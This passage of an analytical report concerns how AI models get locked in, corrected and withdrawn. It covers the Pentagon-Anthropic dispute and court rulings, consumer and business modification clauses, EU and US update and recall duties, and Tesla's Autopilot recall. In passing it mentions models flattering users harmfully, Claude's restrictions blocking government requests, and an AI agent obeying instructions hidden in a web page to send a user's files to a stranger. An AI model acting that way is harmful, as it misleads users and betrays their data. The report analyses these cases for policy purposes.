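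Part of the investment was in staff's knowledge of which prompts Claude handled badly and which answers they needed to check. Kahn worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Some developers could lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One official said that staff had gone back to doing certain tasks by hand in Excel.

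*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete. The department had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). That was seven months after the removal order and about five weeks after the 180 days ran out. The Korean article attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

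The seven months are only a rough measure of how long replacement had to take. Some staff deliberately moved slowly, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting a settlement. A department that faced an immediate cut-off might have switched faster, but to a worse substitute.

### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to bring two cases because the government had designated it under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused a law aimed at sabotage. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

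The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

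The two courts also gave different accounts of Anthropic's technical control. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had blocked government users' requests more than once. Lin examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the two disputed restrictions in the military deployment existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

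On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The second designation remains in force for now.

### Who was holding up whom

Both sides complained of something close to hold-up. Hegseth said that the military would never be "held hostage" by technology companies. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its restrictions. If so, the department might have needed a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation, when a refusal would do it the most harm.

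There is little evidence that Anthropic used this position to extract better terms. Its restrictions had applied throughout the relationship, and the department, not Anthropic, wanted to change them. An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government first argued in court filings that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with future versions.

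The department's conduct was closer to hold-up, since it demanded new terms after Anthropic had invested in clearances and specialised models. But a customer may reasonably ask for different terms in a new deployment, and most of the department's leverage came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, while the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

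In the bargaining example, a developer in this position concedes. Anthropic did not, which suggests that it valued the restrictions more than what it expected to lose, or thought the courts would reduce that loss. It may also have feared for its reputation, because it had told the public and its staff that these limits were essential. The department also had reason to hold firm, because other suppliers would have seen a concession as a precedent. The public threats probably made compromise harder for both sides.

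The department quickly gained alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, and DW later reported agreements with other AI companies. The disagreement over safeguards continued, and OpenAI added limits on surveillance after its staff and the public protested. The government still wanted some of what Anthropic offered. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited in the California case.

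### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office was in a weaker position with Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for its branches. Horizon, introduced in 1999, was ordinary software whose errors could make money appear to be missing. More than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, and other branch workers were convicted in cases that relied on its data. In December 2019 the High Court in London ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

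The Post Office still could not leave Fujitsu, because it had no replacement for the system that thousands of branches used to serve customers and keep their accounts. An attempt to move to IBM in the mid-2010s had failed, and witnesses told the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams that a later replacement, built in-house, was late and over budget. The Post Office extended its contract with Fujitsu from March 2023 to 2024, then to 2025, 2026 and 2027.

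Replacement time mattered more here than in the dispute over Claude because the Post Office needed Fujitsu to keep Horizon running. The Department of Defense already had a working copy of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, an official phase-out period and several rival suppliers. The government owns the Post Office, but the Post Office could not threaten a supplier as Hegseth did. Its dependence does not prove that Fujitsu exploited the Post Office. When a customer's own replacement project has failed, an extension can be the cheapest choice even if the supplier charges only a fair price.

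The extensions also do not measure how long lock-in delayed the correction of Horizon's faults. Fujitsu could fix individual bugs without the Post Office changing supplier, and for years the Post Office insisted the system was reliable. Much of the harm came from that denial and from prosecuting people based on Horizon's data. The Post Office could have stopped those prosecutions at any time without replacing any software.

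## Contract terms that let a provider change an AI service

The Department of Defense could negotiate its own agreement with Anthropic, but most users and small operators have to accept the developer's standard terms. These terms usually include a *unilateral modification clause*, which lets one party change the contract or the service without a new agreement. Such a clause can let the developer rewrite the contract (for example, to limit customers' right to sue), change how the model behaves (as OpenAI does when it makes ChatGPT less flattering), or end a customer's access.

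A model's retirement can count as either a change to a service or the end of one. An operator who requests a model by name loses access to it on the shutdown date. A subscriber who loses GPT-4o still has ChatGPT, so their service has probably changed rather than ended. The distinction affects how much notice the developer must give and whether it owes any money.

### Consumer terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January and apply outside Europe, allow the company to update its terms and its services. It may do so for safety or "in the usual course of developing our Services", among other reasons. OpenAI promises users at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that "materially adversely impact" them. It makes no such promise about changes to the services, so it did not break this clause when it gave subscribers 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's removal.

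The equivalent promise in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* leaves out the words "to these Terms", and its heading mentions both the terms and the services. A European subscriber could therefore argue that OpenAI must give 30 days' notice before it removes a model. If this wording already applied in January 2026, 15 days' notice was too short for anyone the removal materially harmed. OpenAI could reply that losing one model among several does not materially harm a user. OpenAI also warns European users that it does not promise to keep the services "in their current form for any particular period of time".

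Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) give the company more freedom in the United States. Anthropic may modify, suspend or discontinue its services "at any time without notice to you", although it says it will try to give reasonable warning before discontinuing a service. Users accept new terms by continuing to use the service after Anthropic posts them.

A separate version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) applies to consumers in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under it, Anthropic promises 30 days' notice, where feasible, of changes that materially reduce the service. A subscriber who leaves because of a material change gets a refund for the unused period.

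Google's general agreement covers many services. In the US version, Google (2026) promises "reasonable advance notice" of material changes that harm people's use of a service, except in urgent situations such as preventing abuse. In the EEA version, Google (2026) also promises to change services only for valid reasons. It must email users a description of a harmful change and tell them that they can end the contract if the harm is more than minor.

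| Terms | Effective date | Notice of contract changes | Notice of service changes | Refund after an unwelcome change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | 1 January 2026 | 30 days if materially adverse | No set period | Only if OpenAI discontinues the service |
| OpenAI, Europe | Not shown | 30 days if materially adverse | Arguably the same 30 days | Only what the law requires, after the first 14 days |
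| Anthropic, United States | 8 October 2025 | No set period | None promised | Only if Anthropic ends the subscription |
| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | 8 October 2025 | 30 days, with exceptions for law and security | 30 days where feasible, if material | Yes, for the unused period |
| Google, United States | 30 July 2026 | "Reasonable" if material | "Reasonable" if material and harmful | None stated |
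| Google, EEA | 30 July 2026 | "Reasonable" if material | "Reasonable" if harmful | Right to end the contract, with no refund stated |

None of these agreements defines "material", and they apply the word to different things. OpenAI's test is the effect on the user, so someone who had come to depend on a model's manner might be able to argue that a change to it was material. Anthropic's test in Europe is whether a change reduces the features, availability or functionality of the service. Under that test, a change that made a model colder but kept all its features might easily not count as material.

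The companies also reserve the right to end an individual's access. OpenAI may do so if a person's use could cause risk or harm to "our users", which presumably includes that person. It could therefore close the account of someone it believed the chatbot was harming, without changing the model for anyone else. Anthropic can end a US subscription bought through its website for any reason if it refunds the unused part. In the EEA it must also give 30 days' notice.

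### Business terms

Businesses that use OpenAI's models sign a different agreement. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI promises to notify a customer if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate, and must give 30 days' written notice. OpenAI has since revised the agreement, but a version captured on 19 August 2026 still had a five-business-day limit, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas.

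Five days is very little time to find out what an update has broken. Xu and Wu had to ask each question 50 times to separate real regressions from chance, and most of the operators Kim studied did not migrate until after a shutdown. OpenAI also decides whether to send the notice. If an update raised the average score, OpenAI could honestly consider it an improvement and not notify a business, even if the service had become worse at that business's tasks.

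Leaving may also be expensive. If the agreement ends for any reason except "termination by Customer for cause", the customer must immediately pay the rest of its minimum commitment. Suppose an operator has committed to spend $1.2 million in a year and has paid $500,000 when an update removes something it needs. The operator can reasonably argue that this is cause for termination, but the clause on updates does not make clear whether it is. If the operator terminates and loses that argument, it owes the remaining $700,000.

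OpenAI guarantees that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This doesn't cover undocumented behaviour, which operators come to depend on, as Hyrum's law predicts. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that it will correct defects.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect in May 2024, a change to the contract applied 30 days after Anthropic posted it or notified the customer, or immediately if a change in the law required it. No change applied retroactively. Anthropic could end the agreement without cause on 30 days' notice, and a customer could do so immediately. Anthropic has since replaced these terms with a version that ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to 17 June 2025. Anthropic says it emails customers when it updates its commercial terms.

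Some products come with less protection than the main agreement. OpenAI's *Service Terms* allow the company to remove a custom GPT "at any time for any reason without notice", though a small business could have spent weeks building it. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cover programmes that give approved customers access to restricted models or features. Anthropic may change or end such a programme with whatever notice the programme's own rules provide, which may be none. This lets the company respond quickly if a restricted capability proves dangerous, but gives those customers little reason to build anything expensive to replace.

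### Notice and assent in the United States

A company that reserves the right to change a contract must still tell its customers when it does so. The leading case is *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from AOL. Talk America took over the business, added charges and a clause requiring arbitration, and posted the new contract on its website without notifying him. He kept using the service for four years. The court held that the new terms did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes and he could not accept an offer he did not know about.

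The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Stover v. Experian* (2020). Rachel Stover had bought a credit-score subscription and later cancelled it. Four years after signing up, she visited the company's website once, and the court held that this visit did not bind her to the terms then posted there.

Emailing users new terms can make those terms binding if the company can prove that it gave proper notice. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon said it had emailed new terms to its delivery drivers, but it did not produce the email or show that Jackson, a driver, had received it. The Ninth Circuit therefore applied the older terms. In 2016, a federal trial court in California held that Facebook users had accepted revised terms by continuing to use the site after the company notified them by email and on the site.

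A company's broad power to rewrite a contract can also undermine its own rights. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), customers of the film-rental company sued because it had shared their rental choices on Facebook. Blockbuster asked a federal court in Texas to send the dispute to arbitration. The court refused because Blockbuster could change the terms whenever it liked, and nothing stopped it from applying a change to disputes that had already arisen. Blockbuster could therefore have escaped its own duty to arbitrate, which made its promise *illusory*, the legal term for a promise that does not bind the person who makes it.

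OpenAI's consumer terms require arbitration even of claims that arose before the terms existed, a feature that troubled the Texas court. But OpenAI gives notice of materially adverse changes and lets users reject an update to the arbitration rules within 30 days and keep the last version they accepted. This makes its legal position much stronger than Blockbuster's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also choose California law for their US consumers, and California courts have sometimes upheld a one-sided clause by ruling that the company must use it in good faith.

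The *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, which the American Law Institute approved in 2022, sets a stricter standard. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and its restatements influence courts but don't bind them. Under the standard, a business must give consumers reasonable notice of a changed term and a reasonable chance to reject it while continuing under the old one. OpenAI's opt-out for arbitration follows this model, but users who object to other changes can only stop using the service. Even under the stricter standard, a company that is free to end a monthly subscription could get much the same result by ending it and offering a new contract.

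These cases all concern changes to the contract. A customer who wins one gets the old terms back, which would do little for a subscriber who wants the old model. If the old terms already allowed the developer to change the model, changing it does not breach them.

The subscriber could try to rely on a promise made outside the contract. After the August 2025 protest, for example, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal of GPT-4o. OpenAI's terms include a clause making them the entire agreement, so it would be hard to treat his statement as part of the contract. The promise might matter more in a claim for deception, because a company can break consumer-protection law by misleading people outside the contract.

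In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned AI companies that they might be acting unfairly or deceptively if they began sharing customers' data, or training AI on it, and disclosed this only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to their terms. One of its examples was 1Health, a genetic-testing company that the FTC had accused in 2023 of widening its right to share data without properly telling existing customers. The warning dealt with data rather than model behaviour. The case for extending it to model behaviour is strongest where a company has sold a subscription by promoting a particular model and then replaces that model without telling anyone. A developer that announces and explains a safety correction faces much less legal risk.

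### The European rules

The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive limits what a standard consumer contract may allow. A term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stands.

The directive lists terms that courts may regard as unfair, including a power to alter the contract without a valid reason specified in it and a power to alter the product or service without a valid reason. The list is only a guide, and it allows a company to keep the right to change the conditions of an open-ended contract if the company gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave.

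The Digital Content Directive, whose rules have applied since 2022, deals specifically with changes to apps and online services. Article 19 covers a service that a company supplies over a period of time. The company may change it beyond what the law requires to keep it in working order only if it meets several conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
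- The company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's access or use more than slightly, the company must also explain it a reasonable time in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer may then end the contract without charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later, and recover any money paid for the remaining period. The directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money, but the right to end the contract adds little for users of a free chatbot.

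OpenAI's European terms allow changes for "security or safety reasons", which should be a valid reason for most corrections. They also allow changes in "the usual course of developing our Services", but it is less clear that a court would accept this reason, since it could describe almost anything the company does. Google's European terms follow Article 19 closely, including the right to leave after a change that is more than minor.

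The directive has no express exception for emergencies, whereas Google and Anthropic reserve the right to act without advance notice in urgent cases. A court could probably resolve most conflicts by accepting that reasonable notice may be very short when a fault is dangerous. Some urgent repairs may also fall outside Article 19 because the provider needs them to meet its separate legal duty to keep the service in conformity.

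A company can avoid giving consumers the right to terminate by letting them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost, as long as that version still meets the legal standard. This works for a new design or an unpopular feature, but it is much less useful for a correction, because the old version contains the fault. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 would not have qualified for free users, who had to buy a subscription to get the model back.

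People can use an option to keep the old version only if they know about it. In October 2025, Australia's competition and consumer regulator sued Microsoft over adding its AI assistant, Copilot, to its office software. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. A "Classic" plan without Copilot was still available at the old price, but subscribers could find it only by starting to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds. The case rests on Australian law and concerns a commercial change, but a developer could create the same problem by announcing a correction and hiding the customer's alternatives.

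Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also limited the practice of treating silence as consent. In April 2021 it struck down clauses in the standard terms of Postbank, a retail bank. Under these clauses, the bank would propose a change at least two months in advance and assume that customers agreed unless they objected. The court ruled against the clauses because they had almost no limits. The bank could have used customers' inaction to change the central terms of the contract, including what they paid and received.

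Even after the ruling, Article 19 lets a developer make some changes without customers' consent, provided that it states its reasons and meets the other conditions. But a developer that treated silence as consent to unlimited changes would be in a weak position in Germany, even if it had emailed every customer. In the United States, an email followed by continued use may be enough.

Operators get much less help from these rules, because both directives protect consumers and an operator is usually a business.

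### A subscriber who loses a favoured model

Suppose a woman pays $240 or €240 for a year's subscription to a chatbot. After four months, the developer replaces the model she likes with one that flatters users less. It had emailed her 30 days earlier to explain that the change was for safety. She can still use the chatbot, and its other features are the same.

If she lives in the United States and OpenAI's terms apply, she can cancel and keep using the chatbot until the year ends, but she will get no refund. OpenAI refunds unused payments if it discontinues a service, but this service continues with a different model. *Douglas* doesn't help her, because the developer told her about the change and the contract already allowed it. *Harris* might free her from arbitration, but she would still need a legal claim. OpenAI also limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what she paid over the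 previous 12 months, so she could recover at most $240.

If she lives in the EU, the developer has probably met the basic conditions of Article 19, because it had a valid reason for the change, charged her nothing extra and gave clear notice. She can leave and recover the 160 she paid for the remaining eight months only if the change harmed her use of the service more than slightly. Anthropic's European terms offer the same refund after any material change, without mentioning the directive.

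She might find it hard to prove enough harm. Under the directive's introductory text, harm is assessed objectively, based on the service's purpose and the features that are normal for services of its type. A court could accept that her attachment was sincere and still find the new model just as usable. She would have a better case if the developer had advertised the old model as a benefit of the subscription, or if the new model couldn't do a task she had used the old one for.

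The refund changes her decision more than it repairs her loss. Suppose the old model was worth 40 a month to her, and a rival's chatbot, which costs 20 a month, would be worth 25. What she does next depends on how much the corrected model is worth to her:

| Value of corrected model (per month) | With a refund | Without a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Stays | Stays |
| 15 | Leaves | Stays |
| 3 | Leaves | Leaves |

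With a refund, she can use the money to pay for the rival, so she leaves if the corrected model is worth less than 25 a month to her. Without one, she has to pay the rival's 20 a month on top of what she has already spent. The rival is then worth only 5 a month to her after its price, so she stays unless the corrected model is worth less than that.

Even with the refund, moving to the rival leaves her 15 a month worse off than before the change, or 120 over the remaining eight months. Neither legal system requires the developer to compensate her for this loss, which is her quasi-rent. Neither gives her a right to the old model, so the developer can make the correction under both systems. The main legal difference is whether the developer has to let her cancel with a refund.

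### What a broad clause does to the bargain

A broad modification clause makes correction cheaper because the developer doesn't have to buy each customer's consent. In the earlier heat-pump example, reserving the right to change the design cut the client's cost from 6 to 2. Under most of these consumer terms, the developer reserves the right to change the model without paying customers anything.

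The same clause leaves customers' investments unprotected. Under OpenAI's US terms, the company could replace a model because it was harming people or because another was cheaper to run, and would owe subscribers the same either way. Customers who understand this may invest less in any one model. Some of that caution makes models easier to correct, but it is wasteful if a business gives up a useful product because it cannot trust the developer to keep the necessary features.

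A right to a refund makes the developer bear part of the loss its changes cause subscribers. If 100,000 subscribers each had 160 in unused fees and 10% cancelled after a change, the developer would have to return 1.6 million. That would discourage careless changes, but also worthwhile corrections. The European rule limits this effect by excluding minor harm and, in practice, by giving no refund to people who would rather stay.

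Customers can still leave or complain in public, however broad the clause is. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month cancels, OpenAI loses $240 in revenue over a year. That is as much as the subscriber could recover under the liability cap, and they don't need a lawyer to cancel. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 when users protested its removal, even though its present US terms would not have required it to keep the model or warn anyone before removing it.

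## Legal duties to update, patch and recall AI products

A modification clause lets a developer correct a model but doesn't require it to. In the earlier example with 2,000 integrations, the developer left in place a fault causing $12 million in harm, because a fix would have cost it $5 million and saved it only $3.6 million. A regulator can change this result by ordering the correction, and courts can change it by making the developer pay for more than about 42% of the harm.

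European law uses both methods. US law relies mostly on lawsuits, except in industries such as carmaking, where a regulator can order a recall.

### Updates owed to European consumers

Four EU laws bear on the correction of a deployed system:

| Law | What triggers it | Who is responsible | For how long | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive | An app or online service no longer meets the contract or the legal standard | The business that sold it to the consumer | The whole contract, for a continuous service | Free repair, then a price cut or an end to the contract |
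| Product Liability Directive | A defective product injures someone, or damages personal property or data | The manufacturer, including an AI developer | Usually 10 years | Compensation |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A security weakness in a product | The manufacturer | Normally at least five years | Free security updates and, if necessary, recall |
| AI Act, Article 20 | A high-risk AI system breaks the Act's rules | The provider, usually the company that developed the system | No end date | Correction, disabling, withdrawal or recall |

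The European Union's Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), applies most clearly to an ordinary chatbot subscription. It limits the changes a company may make, as the last section described, but it also requires the company to supply the updates, including security updates, that keep the service in line with the contract and with what consumers can reasonably expect.

The seller of an AI product may be unable to retrain the underlying model. Suppose a company sells a tutoring app built on another company's model, and the model gives pupils wrong answers. The tutoring company owes its customers a working service. It can add a filter, move to another snapshot of the model or change developers, and then try to recover its costs from the original developer. The legal duty to correct the product therefore falls first on a business that may itself be locked in to the developer's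 model.

### Liability for a missing update

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), also protects third parties who have no contract. It makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. "Product" now includes software, and lawmakers wrote in the introductory text that this covers AI systems and programs people use over the internet.

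The directive applies to products that companies first place on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. A model released in November 2026 could therefore fall outside the new rules, unless its developer later modifies it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product. Courts may also have to decide whether the product is the chatbot, which may have been on sale for years, or the model inside it.

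Correcting an old model should seldom bring it under the new rules, because few corrections would count as substantial modifications. Unless product safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A correction that only makes a model safer would not meet this test, but one that reduced flattery and made the model worse at recognising a crisis might.

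Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the software was within their control and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control until it shuts the model down.

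The directive does not oblige anyone to supply an update, so a developer can still leave a fault in place and compensate the victims. The rule on missing updates may also apply only to cybersecurity. The article refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which could include one that stops a model encouraging self-harm, but the introductory text discusses missing updates only in connection with cybersecurity. This uncertainty makes little difference for many faults in a model's behaviour, because they were present at release. If a model was already dangerously flattering when it was released, for example, its developer could not use the defence that the defect arose later.

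A manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if installing it was beyond its control, for example because the product's owner ignored it. A developer could make the same argument about an operator that kept using a faulty model snapshot after a corrected version came out. The argument is weak for a hosted model, because the developer is still running the snapshot and could shut it down, but it may persuade a court if the developer had warned the operator and the operator had asked for more time.

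An injured person can claim full compensation from the operator whose product contains the model, or from the developer if the model made the product defective. An operator that pays can then seek a contribution from the developer under national law. Neither company can use its terms to reduce what the victim receives, so a liability cap like OpenAI's would not affect the victim's claim. The directive does not compensate operators for their own losses, because it protects only natural persons and does not cover purely financial harm.

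Victims will often struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely for the court to presume it. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but they should still increase the share of the harm that developers expect to pay for, and therefore the number of faults that developers find worth fixing.

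A company may put off a correction for fear that it will look like an admission. Under the directive, however, a court cannot find an old version defective solely because the company released a better one. A recall counts as evidence of a defect but does not create a presumption of one.

### Security faults

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to update their products, but only for security. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any weakness that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours of learning about it. From 11 December 2027, they must also fix weaknesses without delay and supply the updates free. This duty lasts for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are subject to the reporting rule, but not to the other duties unless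 the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

The kind of weakness the Act covers probably includes an AI agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page and sending its user's files to a stranger, but it does not include a chatbot flattering its users. Manufacturers that fail to provide security updates can also be liable for the consequences under the Product Liability Directive, according to a passage of the Act reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*.

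The Act covers a hosted service only if the service is part of a product that needs it to perform one of its functions, and the product's manufacturer developed the service or had it developed. The Act would probably cover a chatbot's phone app and the developer's servers behind it, but probably not a chatbot that people reach only through a website. If an operator sells an app that relies on an independent developer's model, the Act would cover the app but might not cover the hosted model.

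Manufacturers must supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so that customers can get a repair without accepting an unwanted redesign. A developer can do this when the repair is a filter. It is much harder when the repair requires retraining, which changes many behaviours together, and the developer could then argue that separation is not feasible.

The Act also deals with switching costs. A manufacturer may stop fixing older versions of a program if their users can move to the newest one free of charge and without paying to adapt the hardware or software they use with it. In the running example, each operator spends $5,000 adapting its integration. If the Act covered that model, those operators could argue that the developer must keep fixing the old version or reimburse them. No court has decided such a case, because the rule does not yet apply.

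### Corrective action under the AI Act

Article 20 of the AI Act comes closest to a general duty to correct an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall takes systems already in use out of service. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the businesses using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and notify the authorities.

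These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 20 would not have required OpenAI to correct GPT-4o's flattery.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Suppose a company sells a hiring system in November 2027 and later finds that it treats older applicants unfairly. If the company redesigns the system, it will have to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it may prefer to make a small repair, or none. The exemption gives the company a reason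 to keep the fault, in addition to any pressure from its customers.

The EU's AI Office can order corrections to the AI systems it supervises directly, and it can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. A developer with $3.65 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $500,000 a day. In the example with 2,000 integrations, the developer was $1.4 million better off leaving the fault in place, but three days of penalties at that rate would exceed the gain.

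Other parts of the Act already apply to general-purpose AI. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from supplying systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system designed for another purpose if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent and correct this. Providers must therefore keep repairing their safeguards as they learn of ways around them, even for systems that were on sale before the ban began.

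### The American duties to warn and recall

No general US federal statute requires a developer to patch a chatbot. Each state's courts decide what a seller owes its customers after a sale, and many consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998.

Section 10 makes a seller liable for harm that results from its failure to warn customers after a sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned them. Four conditions must hold:

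- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people at risk and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the danger.
- It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A toaster manufacturer may not meet the second condition because it does not know who owns its toasters. A chatbot developer can usually email its subscribers or show a message inside the app. If courts treat a chatbot as a product, its developer will find it hard to argue that warning users was impractical. The duty lasts as long as the conditions hold. However, a warning does not remove the fault, and it may do little for someone who is already delusional and trusts the chatbot more than its developer.

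Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and then carried it out carelessly. A developer that does nothing may therefore be safer under this section than one that carries out a recall carelessly.

That advantage is probably smaller for a hosted model, because the developer supplies the model again every day, whereas a toaster maker sells each toaster once. A person injured in June could argue that the developer was still supplying a product it had known since March to be defective, and would then not need to rely on the duty to recall.

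### Whether a chatbot is a product

Sections 10 and 11 apply only to products, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Whether a chatbot counts as a product also affects *strict liability*, which does not require a victim to prove that the seller was careless.

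The most important ruling for people suing developers came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Character.AI user who had killed himself. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that she rejected the argument that software can never be a product. She was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled.

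The judge's distinction is hard to apply to flattery. Age checks are clearly part of an app's design. A tendency to flatter also comes from design decisions, made during training, but it reaches users only through words. In the coordinated California cases against OpenAI, the plaintiffs complain of ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", according to the National Law Review. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in those proceedings, and another National Law Review article says that this description, if the court accepted it, would decide whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

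*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, published by the University of Minnesota's law journals in March 2026, says it is unclear whether strict liability will extend to language models. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has again denied that ChatGPT is a product, this time in three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

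A developer that avoids product liability could still be liable for negligence. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court would not extend product liability to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Negligence requires proof that a company failed to take reasonable care. A developer that found a dangerous fault and withheld a ready correction to avoid losing subscribers would give a jury strong evidence of that failure.

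### Tesla's Autopilot recall

American carmakers have a much stronger duty to fix defects. A manufacturer that decides one of its vehicles has a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify the owners and provide a remedy, which is free for at least 15 years after the vehicle's first sale. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. The law covers a vehicle's software as well as its hardware, and some recalls don't require owners to return the car.

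In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after several cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. Autopilot can control a car's speed and keep it in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA examined 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

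Tesla disagreed with this analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. Tesla sent the remedy over the internet. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from motorways, and suspended that feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

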